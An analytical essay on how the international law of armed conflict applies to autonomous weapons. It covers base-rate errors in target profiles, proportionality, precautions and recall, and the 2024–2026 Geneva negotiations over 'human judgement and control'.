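This example and its numbers are invented. A commander expects enemy armour on a country road and releases a group of loitering munitions over it for three hours. In that time, 10 enemy armoured vehicles and 490 civilian vehicles pass. The target profile matches 95% of the armoured vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. Each match leads to one strike, and there are enough munitions for all of them.

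On average, the weapon will correctly strike 9.5 of the 10 vehicles (95%) and wrongly strike 9.8 of the other 490 (2%). About half of all the strikes (9.8 out of 19.3) will therefore hit civilians.

This surprises people because the software is good. It classifies nearly 98% of the 500 vehicles correctly. But there are 49 civilian vehicles for every armoured one, so even a small error rate among them produces as many strikes as a high success rate among the few real targets. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. As a formula, the share of strikes that hit civilians is

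(civilian vehicles × false-match rate) ÷ (civilian vehicles × false-match rate + enemy vehicles × true-match rate).

The commander can change the traffic, the match rates or both:

| Plan | Enemy vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes hitting civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: whole road, three hours | 10 | 490 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
| Narrower place: a stretch near the front that most civilians have left | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
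| Shorter time: half an hour at night, after a scout drone reports a column | 8 | 40 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Narrower target type: only tracked vehicles with a gun turret | 10 | 490 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Shorter time and narrower type together | 8 | 40 | 5.6 | 0.04 | under 1% |

The rows for a narrower target type assume that the stricter profile matches 0.1% of civilian vehicles and 70% of the armoured vehicles, because it will miss the wheeled ones. The commander accepts hitting fewer enemy vehicles to hit far fewer civilian ones. To get a similar result on the original road while still matching 95% of the armour, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate twentyfold, from 2% to about 0.1%.

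The commander also doesn't know how many enemy vehicles will come. If the column takes another route, the original plan still produces an average of 9.8 strikes, all on civilian vehicles.

Real errors would not be spread so evenly. A 2% average may mean that the weapon never attacks cars but attacks every cement mixer. A commander who knew this could check for a nearby quarry. The 2% figure may also come from a dry test range, and the false-match rate may be 10% in mud.

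Article 51 sets no permitted percentage, but the original plan would be very hard to defend. The ICRC discusses almost the same case and says that activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Schmitt also uses a road with mixed traffic as his example of a place where an army may not use a weapon that can't distinguish lawful from unlawful targets.

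They would probably disagree about the plans lower in the table. Under the ICRC's wording, even the 4% plan looks doubtful, because the commander can still foresee that a civilian vehicle might trigger a strike. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* would allow such a plan if destroying the armour mattered enough, no more discriminate weapon was available and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. On that view, harm from foreseen errors is incidental, like the harm from a bomb's blast.

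The article supports this with an invented example. An enemy command centre in a city holds mostly soldiers, along with five to ten civilians. A precision bomb would kill everyone inside. A drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, since it kills fewer people. The obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone shoots at them. The article replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone, so the only attacker is the commander, and her target is the command centre.

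This argument is persuasive for the command centre, where it would be perverse if the law favoured a bomb over a drone. It is weaker for the road. The command centre is itself a military objective and the drone stays inside it, but a public road carrying 490 civilian vehicles is not normally a military objective, so each strike has to be justified by the vehicle it hits. The ICRC and the United States also count attacks differently. The ICRC treats each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, which must satisfy the law on its own. The United States says that firing a weapon may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating one may not be an attack at all.

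### The case that machines may do better

Defenders of autonomous weapons also argue more broadly that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and often wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Schmitt recalls that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq after flying past them for a close look and mistaking them for Iraqi ones.

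Schmitt also thinks critics underestimate sensors. By 2013, he writes, sensors could measure an object's size and speed, identify its type of propulsion and material, detect its sound and intercept its radio signals. Soldiers often have less information. Fighter pilots, for example, routinely fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see, and nobody seriously argues that this makes the missiles unlawful. Enemies have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and some will fool sensors too.

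Schmitt proposes programming weapons to account for doubt. The law forbids an attack only when there is enough doubt about the target to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A weapon could therefore estimate how likely a target is to be lawful and hold fire if the estimate is below a threshold that people have set. It would lower the estimate if its sensors suggested a child and raise it if the person fired a weapon. Schmitt admits that this would be very challenging, particularly because the right threshold changes with the situation. But he says international humanitarian law requires what is reasonable, not perfection, from both humans and machines.

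The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further, arguing in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots may eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers, and could reduce civilian casualties even if imperfect. IEEE Spectrum gives some of his reasons. Designers can leave out anger and frustration, and computers can combine information from more sources before firing than a person could in the time available. A robot can also take risks to protect civilians, such as waiting for a better look at a man who might be armed, when a soldier might shoot first to save his own life. Arkin suggests limiting robots to tasks such as countering snipers, clearing rooms or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states. He wants armies to field them only once they spare civilians better than soldiers do.

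The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) mostly compares newer weapons with older ones. It says that commanders misidentify civilians in good faith, especially when armed groups hide among them, and that better data analysis could help. It points to the CBU-105, an American bomb that releases smaller munitions with sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles, whereas older cluster bombs scatter theirs unguided. It also mentions the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The bridge example shows the value of accurate guidance, but not whether software can choose targets, because people had chosen the bridge.

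The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons on ethical grounds, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than other critics have acknowledged. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compares humans and machines in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to opponents who find him too optimistic about technology.

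Comparing these weapons with real soldiers is right, but it settles less than supporters of the comparison suggest. A soldier who misidentifies one lorry can look harder at the next, while a faulty profile repeats the error in every copy of the weapon until someone notices. And the standard of reasonable care applies to the person using the weapon. A commander who knows that a profile has a 2% error rate and launches over a busy road can't defend herself by showing that frightened soldiers would have done worse, unless sending those soldiers was the realistic alternative.

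### What the evidence from war shows

The Vincennes and Black Hawk cases are good evidence that people make terrible mistakes, but weaker evidence that a machine would have avoided them. The Vincennes's computers had the correct altitude, but a fully automatic ship would have held its fire only if its target profile excluded an unidentified aircraft that was climbing as it approached.

Automatic defences on ships have the longest record of lawful use, which supports the case for autonomous weapons. But missiles are easy to recognise at sea, so that record doesn't show how a drone would perform in a village.

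The recent cases from Ukraine also provide little evidence about whether a target profile can separate lawful from unlawful targets. According to the Ukrainian account, the Zaporizhzhia deaths resulted from a navigation error, not a failure to recognise a target. Nobody has published how many other people or vehicles the drones at Bakhmut detected, or whether any of the reported dead had been trying to surrender.

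*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. It examined early American use in Somalia of Project Maven, a programme that applies AI to military targeting. Civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, according to the investigation, which found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against confident claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it does not show that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. The comparison also tests people using AI, since Maven is a decision-support system, whereas Arkin's claim is about weapons that work without people.

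## Proportionality and precautions when the strike is not known in advance

An autonomous weapon whose target profile matched only tanks could still carry out an unlawful strike, because a tank can stand beside a school. Before striking a lawful target, attackers must weigh the likely harm to civilians against the value of hitting it (proportionality) and do what they feasibly can to reduce that harm (precautions). According to the report of an ICRC expert meeting, incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker has met both requirements. The user of an autonomous weapon must meet them without knowing where or when the strike will happen.

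### The proportionality test

Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) treats such a disproportionate attack as a kind of indiscriminate attack. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon attacks not to launch one that fails this test, and Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack that fails it to be cancelled or suspended.

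Expected civilian harm means civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count. The ICRC includes indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen it. Such harm includes the foreseeable deaths of hospital patients two days after a strike on a radar cuts the hospital's power.

A concrete and direct military advantage has to be substantial and fairly close, so a commander may not count a vague hope that the attack will lower enemy morale. The advantage also changes as the war develops. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage the day before an enemy column reaches it, but very little once the column has crossed.

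The Protocol does not define "excessive" or set a ratio. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and a fixed number would give absurd results. A limit of five civilian deaths per tank would allow an attack that killed five civilians to destroy a broken-down tank in a field, but forbid one that killed six to stop a tank shelling a crowded town. Armies use numbers internally. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for air strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians, but that threshold determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful.

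As with distinction, courts judge an attacker by what she could have expected, not by what happened. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders necessarily base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard protects a commander who was misled, but not one who failed to consult the information available.

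### What collateral-damage software leaves out

Before bombing a known building, planners estimate the civilian harm from the weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be inside them at the time of the strike. Software can do much of this work, but estimating collateral damage is only the first of three parts that the philosopher Maciek Zając identifies in a proportionality judgement. Collateral-damage software does not address the other two, which are assessing the anticipated advantage and deciding whether the damage is excessive.

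A commander cannot tell from a forecast of four deaths how much military value the target has at the time of the strike, or whether four deaths are too many. Programmers could give every type of target a score for military value, but the score would be an earlier guess, and the value may have changed since.

The estimate also requires a location. For an autonomous weapon, planners would have to repeat it for each place and hour in which the weapon might strike. That is feasible for a short stretch of road on one night, but hardly for a whole district over a week.

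### When the judgement has to be made

The ICRC considers the attack to begin when a person activates the weapon. By definition, nobody intervenes after that, so people can only make the legal assessments beforehand. The ICRC cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes.

The ICRC therefore applies the same test to proportionality as to distinction: every strike the weapon might make while it is active must be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Part of this is agreed. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023), compliance depends on whether the people responsible can reasonably foresee and limit a weapon's effects. Governments still dispute whether unpredictability is enough reason to ban a weapon.

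In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. If the weapon selects the target, the proportionality rule therefore applies only after launch, not when the weapon is activated. Commanders must still comply, and Sari gives them three ways to do so. The weapon can send information back so that a person makes the assessment, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians might be harmed.

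Bringing a person back into the decision slows the attack and requires a working communications link. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the judgements it requires. A weapon making those judgements itself would also need information from elsewhere. If the enemy brigade it is attacking has just agreed to surrender, destroying another of the brigade's vehicles may now have almost no military value, and the weapon's cameras will not show this. Breaking off the attack is technically easier, but a weapon that does so often is less useful.

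Sari is right that a judgement made at launch is incomplete, but proportionality can still apply before the weapon picks a target. Article 57 requires commanders to "refrain from deciding to launch" a disproportionate attack, and launching is the last decision the user of an unsupervised weapon makes. If the rule applied only once the weapon picked a target, as Sari argues, a commander could release such a weapon over an area that includes a crowded market, and nobody could act on the rule by the time it applied. It makes more sense to require an assessment at activation, and another later if anyone can make one.

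### Each strike, or the attack as a whole?

States disagree about how much to count as civilian harm and as military advantage when judging proportionality. The ICRC lists ten parties to Protocol I, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Australia, that have declared that military advantage means the advantage of an attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The United States, though not a party, takes the same view in its military manual.

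It is reasonable to assess an attack's military advantage as part of the wider operation. In 1944 the Allies bombed targets around Calais partly to persuade German commanders that the invasion would land there. Many of those raids achieved little in themselves, and their value lay in protecting the Normandy landings. Assessing each raid alone would have left out most of the advantage.

It is hard to decide where an attack as a whole ends. The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik addresses this in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), and a summary by the Asser Institute (2024) gives his example. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock she activates it again, against four tanks guarding the main routes into a city, and it fires six shots. She has launched 13 attacks if each shot counts as an attack, eight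 if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method, which groups strikes by how close they are in time and space, gives five, presumably because the platoon counts once and the tanks on the separate routes count individually.

Whether each shot or each activation counts as an attack determines how much a weapon may do on a single legal assessment. Autonomous weapons could become unusable if every shot needed its own assessment, but treating each activation as one attack would let an army group a week of strikes across a province and weigh all the civilian deaths against one large military advantage.

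The ICRC accepts part of the declaring states' position. It says that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that strikes count as parts of one attack only if they are suitably related, for instance because they aim to destroy one composite objective. If loitering munitions strike several radars as part of an assault on an air-defence network, the commander may count what each strike contributes to breaking the network. But if the munitions are destroying whatever enemy vehicles they find, she has to justify each strike by the advantage of destroying that vehicle.

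### An invented example: ten places on a road

Suppose a commander releases a munition with a single warhead over a road to destroy one enemy supply lorry. The lorry is equally likely to be at any of ten places when the munition detects it. The commander expects a strike to kill no civilians at nine of them and 30 at the tenth, which is beside a block of flats. This time, assume the weapon never misidentifies a vehicle.

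Nine of the ten possible strikes kill nobody, and the tenth kills 30 people to destroy one lorry, which very few reasonable commanders would defend. The average is (9 × 0 + 1 × 30) ÷ 10 = 3 expected deaths. A commander might argue that three deaths are not excessive for a lorry full of shells, even though no possible strike kills three people.

The declarations on the attack as a whole do not justify using the average. They allow a commander to add up the advantages of connected actions that she expects to take place, but the strike will happen at only one of the ten places.

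They matter more if she sends ten munitions against a convoy of ten lorries, with one lorry at each place.

| Way of judging | Expected civilian deaths | Military advantage | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One munition, average of the ten places | 3 | One lorry | Arguably lawful |
| One munition, each possible strike judged separately | 0 at nine places, 30 at the tenth | One lorry | Unlawful unless she excludes the tenth place |
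| Ten munitions, attack judged as a whole | 30 | Ten lorries | Open to argument |
| Nine munitions, tenth place excluded | 0 | Nine lorries | Lawful |

The third row is the best case for judging the attack as a whole, since stopping an entire convoy might prevent a defeat. But the last row shows that she can stop nine-tenths of the convoy without killing anyone, so stopping one more lorry beside the flats would have to justify 30 deaths. The last target might be worth more if the ten were radars and the remaining one could still guide missiles at her aircraft. The ICRC would reason the same way, since it assesses each strike in light of the whole attack. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, provided that the declaring states count all the deaths as well as all the advantage.

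One fair objection to the ICRC's approach is that commanders average over uncertain outcomes all the time. If a commander has one known target and a one-in-ten chance that 30 people are sheltering in the cellar, the expected number of deaths is again three, and it seems reasonable for her to consider how likely the worst case is as well as how bad it would be. But in that case she can't remove the risk without giving up the attack, whereas on the road she can, because she knows where the flats are.

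Taken literally, a requirement that every possible strike be lawful would rule out almost any weapon, because a school bus could break down near any target. The ICRC avoids this by limiting the assessment to reasonably foreseeable changes, which leaves much room for disagreement about what a commander should foresee.

### Precautions before launch

Article 57 lists the precautions, most of which attackers must take only as far as feasible. Several treaties and many governments define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari, the military considerations include the danger to troops sent to gather more information, other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft, and which weapons are available. The drafters of the Protocol rejected a text that would have required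 attackers to ensure they had identified their targets correctly. The British delegation objected that this duty would be absolute and unrealistic.

**Verifying the target** comes first. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one that was classified. Operators of the radar-hunting Harpy do the legal classification before launch, when they decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and load their signatures. The munition confirms the specific target when it matches an emission to a loaded signature.

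Engineers have to choose how close a match must be, and there is no agreed legal figure. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for more information even if there is only slight doubt, whereas under the British military manual the target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not lawful, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a single threshold, because the certainty required depends on what the attack would achieve and how much harm a wrong identification would cause. If he is right, a setting acceptable over a minefield may be too low near a village, and somebody has to change it between missions.

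Sari also uses verification to argue against the ICRC's view that people cannot delegate legal determinations to machines. Nobody can confirm a specific target that the weapon has not yet found. If only people may verify, and verification requires a specific target, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. The ICRC could reply that a commander sometimes verifies a target by controlling the surroundings. If she has established that only enemy missiles could trigger a ship's gun, she has in effect verified whichever missile it shoots. That reply works at sea and perhaps in an empty desert, but it gets weaker as more things other than the intended targets could trigger the weapon.

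**Choosing the means and the target** is the precaution that affects autonomous weapons most. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The ICRC says this may require choosing, among several autonomous weapons, the one that a person can quickly stop, or using a non-autonomous weapon if its user could intervene in time to spare civilians. Sari largely agrees, arguing that people must verify a target themselves where they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine, other things being equal, unless the delay would destroy the advantage of attacking.

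When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) separately requires attackers to pick the one that endangers civilians least. If the road has ten equally valuable lorries and there are too few munitions for all of them, this rule alone would exclude the lorry beside the flats. A commander can program the weapon to follow the rule, but only if its map shows the flats.

Attackers must give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. An army can telephone the people inside a known building before bombing it, but the user of an autonomous weapon may be able to say only that vehicles on a 20-kilometre road are in danger between dusk and dawn. That could help people who have somewhere else to go, but a family who cannot tell whether the danger is at their door or 15 kilometres away may reasonably stay. Civilians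 who stay are still protected, so the commander must still count them when assessing proportionality. If another feasible weapon would allow a useful warning, the ICRC thinks the rules may require the attacker to use it instead.

### Who can cancel when the link is gone

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would hit something other than a military objective or do excessive harm to civilians. Unlike the duties to verify targets and choose the means of attack, this duty is not expressly limited to those who plan or decide upon an attack. It is usually read as binding anyone who can stop the attack, including a pilot or drone operator.

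Once the link to an autonomous weapon is gone, no one can cancel the attack. If the weapon sends no video, as reportedly happened in the Bakhmut test, a reason to cancel may not become apparent to anyone either. A commander could argue that she had no duty to cancel, because the law does not require the impossible.

The argument works for artillery. Nobody can recall a shell, but it is in the air for only a minute or so, and the crew may have been watching the target when they fired. A Harpy can search for two and a half hours, according to a source that Sari cites, and in that time refugees can reach a place that was empty at launch. As with the duty to spare the wounded, feasibility can't depend only on what the user could do at the moment of the strike. Otherwise, an army could escape the duty by building the weapon without a radio.

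The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon cannot by itself justify failing to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. So before launch, the commander has to ask whether she could achieve the same result with a weapon she can recall. If she could, and civilians may enter the area, sending the autonomous weapon without a communications link is hard to justify.

Where enemy jammers cut every radio link, a recallable drone may not be an option, and the choice may be between an autonomous weapon, artillery and no attack. A fibre-optic cable might solve the problem over short distances. If jamming cuts a link that was meant to work, the commander can hardly be blamed for losing contact, but she can be blamed for what she set the weapon to do next. Setting a drone to return or destroy itself when it loses contact partly preserves the duty to cancel an attack. If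 the drone instead keeps searching for targets, only its software can cancel the attack.

The December 2025 draft from the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, did not fully settle this. It called on states to ensure that people could deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons had mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a drone with a two-hour timer and no radio would have satisfied the clause. The timer limits how long civilians are in danger, but it does not protect refugees who arrive after an hour.

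### Can limits and automatic aborts do the job?

Defenders of unsupervised weapons can reply that the commander has already written her orders to cancel into the software. She might forbid strikes outside a marked area or within 200 metres of a building, and have the weapon break off its attack if it detects people near the target. The software could abort a strike faster than an operator watching several screens.

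The ICRC says that such features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. Instructions issued in advance are not enough either, since the duty to cancel continues during the attack. This reading of the law is sound, but it leaves open the case in which software would stop every strike that a person could feasibly have stopped. In that case, it is hard to see what further precaution the commander has failed to take.

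Abort functions on real weapons are often much narrower. The Harpy automatically breaks off its attack if the target radar stops transmitting before impact. This mechanism does not detect civilians, so it will not stop the strike if a school bus pulls up beside a radar that is still transmitting.

An abort function that checks for people would do better, but its camera would not detect 30 residents asleep behind a wall. A no-strike zone around the flats would protect them, but not refugees sleeping in a field that was empty when the commander drew the map. She would need both safeguards. Neither would reveal that a small electrical substation supplies a town's water pumps, so someone has to assess indirect harm before launch.

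Sari adds that avoiding civilians is easier than avoiding their property, because a weapon that aborted whenever it might damage a house, car or power line could rarely attack outside a desert. Enemies who learned the rule could protect their vehicles by parking next to houses. The law, however, permits some incidental damage when the target is important enough. An army that relies on automatic aborts must therefore either forgo some lawful attacks or relax the rule, which brings back the judgement about excessive harm that the rule was meant to avoid.

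### When an autonomous weapon might be the lawful choice

The duty to choose the least harmful feasible means applies whether or not a weapon has a human operator. A commander may have both unguided rockets and an autonomous munition that recognises one type of missile launcher. If tests show that the munition would kill far fewer civilians for the same result, she may be legally required to use it. Opponents of autonomous weapons who rely on this rule when it requires a human-operated weapon must also accept it when it requires an autonomous one.

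The Russian delegation made the general version of this argument in September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the Geneva conference. It said that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but gave no examples or figures. Even with them, a claim about autonomous weapons in general would not satisfy Article 57, because the commander has to compare the weapons available to her for the attack she is planning.

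That comparison must cover the whole operation. Rockets fired at a launcher that scouts are watching in an empty field could be safer than a munition that searches a populated valley for two hours, even though the munition's small, accurate warhead may do less damage where it hits. The case for the munition is much stronger when attackers know the launcher is in a small wood with no civilians but can't pinpoint it, because the alternative may be to shell the entire wood and the farms along its edge.

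The requirement would also depend on supply. A commander with only three such munitions may save them for a town, where using them would spare more people. An army that has none does not breach the rule by using the weapons it has. If even the least harmful weapon available would cause excessive harm, the commander has to call off the attack.

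## What human judgement and control require

Most of the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions require a person to form a judgement about an attack and then make the weapon keep to it. Governments have argued for years over what to call this human role, and the three main phrases they use set different requirements.

### Meaningful control, appropriate judgment

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. Campaigners still prefer it, and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement to the November conference, also uses it. Belgium told the Geneva expert group that it and many other governments had started from this phrase and accepted weaker wording as a compromise.

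"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, proposed a well-known one in 2015. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, to have enough information to tell whether the attack is lawful, and to be trained on a properly tested weapon. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also treats an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects where it will be used as a key component. The word "meaningful" clearly excludes someone who presses a button without knowing what it does, but it leaves open whether a commander who carefully chooses the area, hour and target profile has enough control if she can do nothing after launch.

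The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. It does not require anyone to approve each strike, and it sets no minimum level of judgment, because American officials say the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

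The 2023 directive's procedures are stricter than the phrase suggests. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Exemptions include supervised defences against incoming missiles. A weapon must also finish its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further instructions. But the directive is the department's own policy, which it can change or waive without other countries' consent.

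The difference between judgment and control already matters commercially. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's contract with the department, which bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive's central requirement is judgment, so the department's lawyers could argue that this clause prohibits very little.

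### How the Geneva wording changed

The expert group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combined the two traditions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control. Later drafts set weaker requirements.

| Version | What it provided |
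|---|---|
| November 2024 | A ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" |
| December 2025 | Such judgement and control "is needed" for lawful use, and states "should" ensure it |
| July 2026 draft report | "Human judgement and control" are needed to uphold compliance with international law |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" are needed to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict |

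"Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the American directive. It sensibly allows different supervision for an anti-missile gun and a drone over a town, but it leaves each army to decide what its own circumstances require.

Delegations spent much of an afternoon on the September change of word order. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Israel said that "human judgment and control" invited people to infer a duty of continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan objected to the reversal because "human" would then describe only the judgment, and a state could say that the machine controlled itself. The United Kingdom was content with that broader meaning because it regards human control as one part of a wider set of controls.

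A boundary programmed into a drone illustrates what each side meant. The boundary is a control enforced by software, but a person had to decide where to draw it. The chair proposed a second sentence saying that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", which would have met most of Pakistan's concern about who exercises control.

A government's support for the phrase "human control" also does not reliably show what it will accept in practice. In March 2026 the United States rejected the phrase and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which Varella says many delegations found insufficient. In September, however, the American delegation said it considers a responsible chain of human command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm always necessary in an attack. China wanted human control at the core of the text but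 objected to the proposed limits on scale, duration and area. A week later, according to the United Nations record of the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important but insisted that states decide its forms and methods for themselves.

### What control consists of

Weapons are easier to compare by what their users know and can do. Jaura's practical conditions are that users understand the weapon and its surroundings, have time to decide and have the power to intervene. It makes sense to add limits on targets, area and duration.

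The table applies this to three weapons discussed earlier. The last column relies on Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test.

| Part of control | Ship's anti-missile gun on automatic | Harpy searching for radars | Quadcopters at Bakhmut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how it behaves | Good, since the rules are simple and the record long | Fairly good, since it attacks only radar signals that match its list | Unclear, with no published tests |
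| Knowing the setting | Good, since the crew watches the same sea and sky | Good at launch, then declining | Partial, since there was no video |
| Limits on target, area and time | Fast objects near the ship, while the gun is on | One class of target, over a chosen area for a few hours | Apparently anything seen, until the battery ran out |
| Time to decide | Ample before switching to automatic, seconds afterwards | Ample before launch | Ample before launch |
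| Power to intervene | A sailor can stop it | Little or none after launch | None |

Strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. A crew may have no time to consider each missile, but it doesn't need to if its air defence gun can hit only missiles. Singapore used air defence to argue against Ireland's proposal that people must remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It said threats may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That is true of a single shot, but the crew can still turn the gun off when an airliner is due.

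Such trade-offs have limits. Understanding the software thoroughly does not help a commander who does not know who is in the target area, and a stop button is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when to press it. Knowledge of the setting also goes out of date, so the longer a weapon searches, the more its user needs either narrowly defined targets or a way to recall it.

### The four measures and what survived

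The July draft turned these ideas into four measures, listed in paragraph 36(a) to (d). During the final session the chair moved them to paragraph 38 of his working text, and delegations tried to rewrite nearly all of them.

Measure (a) placed autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, taking ethical considerations into account. The United States wanted the assessment to cover the weapon's expected effects, including civilian deaths and damage. The US version would be narrower but easier to check, because an investigator could ask to see a casualty estimate.

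Under (b), those responsible must be able to limit the weapon's effects by restricting the types of target, the duration and the area. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had also listed the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. The chair's September version left this out on the grounds that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that a weapon that needs new authorisation after, say, three strikes cannot repeat the same mistake thirty times. The United States thought it was too weak to require only the ability to limit effects, because the law obliges people to limit them where necessary.

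The measure in (c) prevented a weapon from substantially changing the parameters of its mission unless a human made or authorised the change. Belgium noticed that "a human" could be an employee of the manufacturer approving a request from the weapon, and proposed "a human operating the system". Israel would have forbidden only changes that violate IHL. That would allow a drone to extend its own search area as long as its attacks there were lawful, even though the commander had assessed only the original area.

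Finally, (d) required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in good time. The United States preferred a duty to do this "to the extent feasible" once the weapon no longer served its military purpose. Under that wording alone, a munition hunting tanks could keep searching after refugees arrived in the area, because destroying the tanks would still serve its military purpose. The United States proposed a separate measure for redirecting, suspending or cancelling attacks, also limited to what is feasible.

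Delegations also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. The ICRC and Belgium regarded the measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Australia, Canada and Israel saw them as tools to use when circumstances require. Norway praised the chair for leaving the question open in the introductory sentence.

According to the chair's summary a week later, the adopted report retains a requirement of control and human judgment, an explanation of how people exercise them, and a set of related measures. The limit on changes to the mission evidently survived in some form, since Türkiye stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised. Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute,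 but still called the result a solid basis for negotiations.

### Does the law already require control?

No article of the Geneva Conventions or Additional Protocol I requires "human control" of a weapon. Australia concludes that human control and judgment are a means of complying with IHL, not a separate obligation. Israel says the text should focus on the legal outcome and let states decide how to reach it.

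The ICRC says the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, because existing rules oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It accepts that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Denmark finds no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but thinks that nobody can use an autonomous weapon lawfully without some form of human involvement.

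Suppose a commander releases an untested weapon over an inhabited valley, and by luck it destroys three tanks and harms nobody else. She has very probably still breached the duty to take feasible precautions, because that duty applies before anyone knows the result. The law therefore regulates how people prepare an attack as well as what the attack does. Israel can accept this, because taking precautions is part of complying with the law. Its stronger point is that the rules do not require a person to make a new legal determination for every strike.

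States still disagree about how much power a person must keep after launch. The chair's September text allowed indirect control "provided" that people determined, from the anticipated effects, that the use would comply with the law. Norway feared that a determination before activation would then always be enough, although the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. For example, a commander may take care by studying a valley for hours before launch, but lack the capacity to intervene when she learns by radio that villagers are fleeing along the road.

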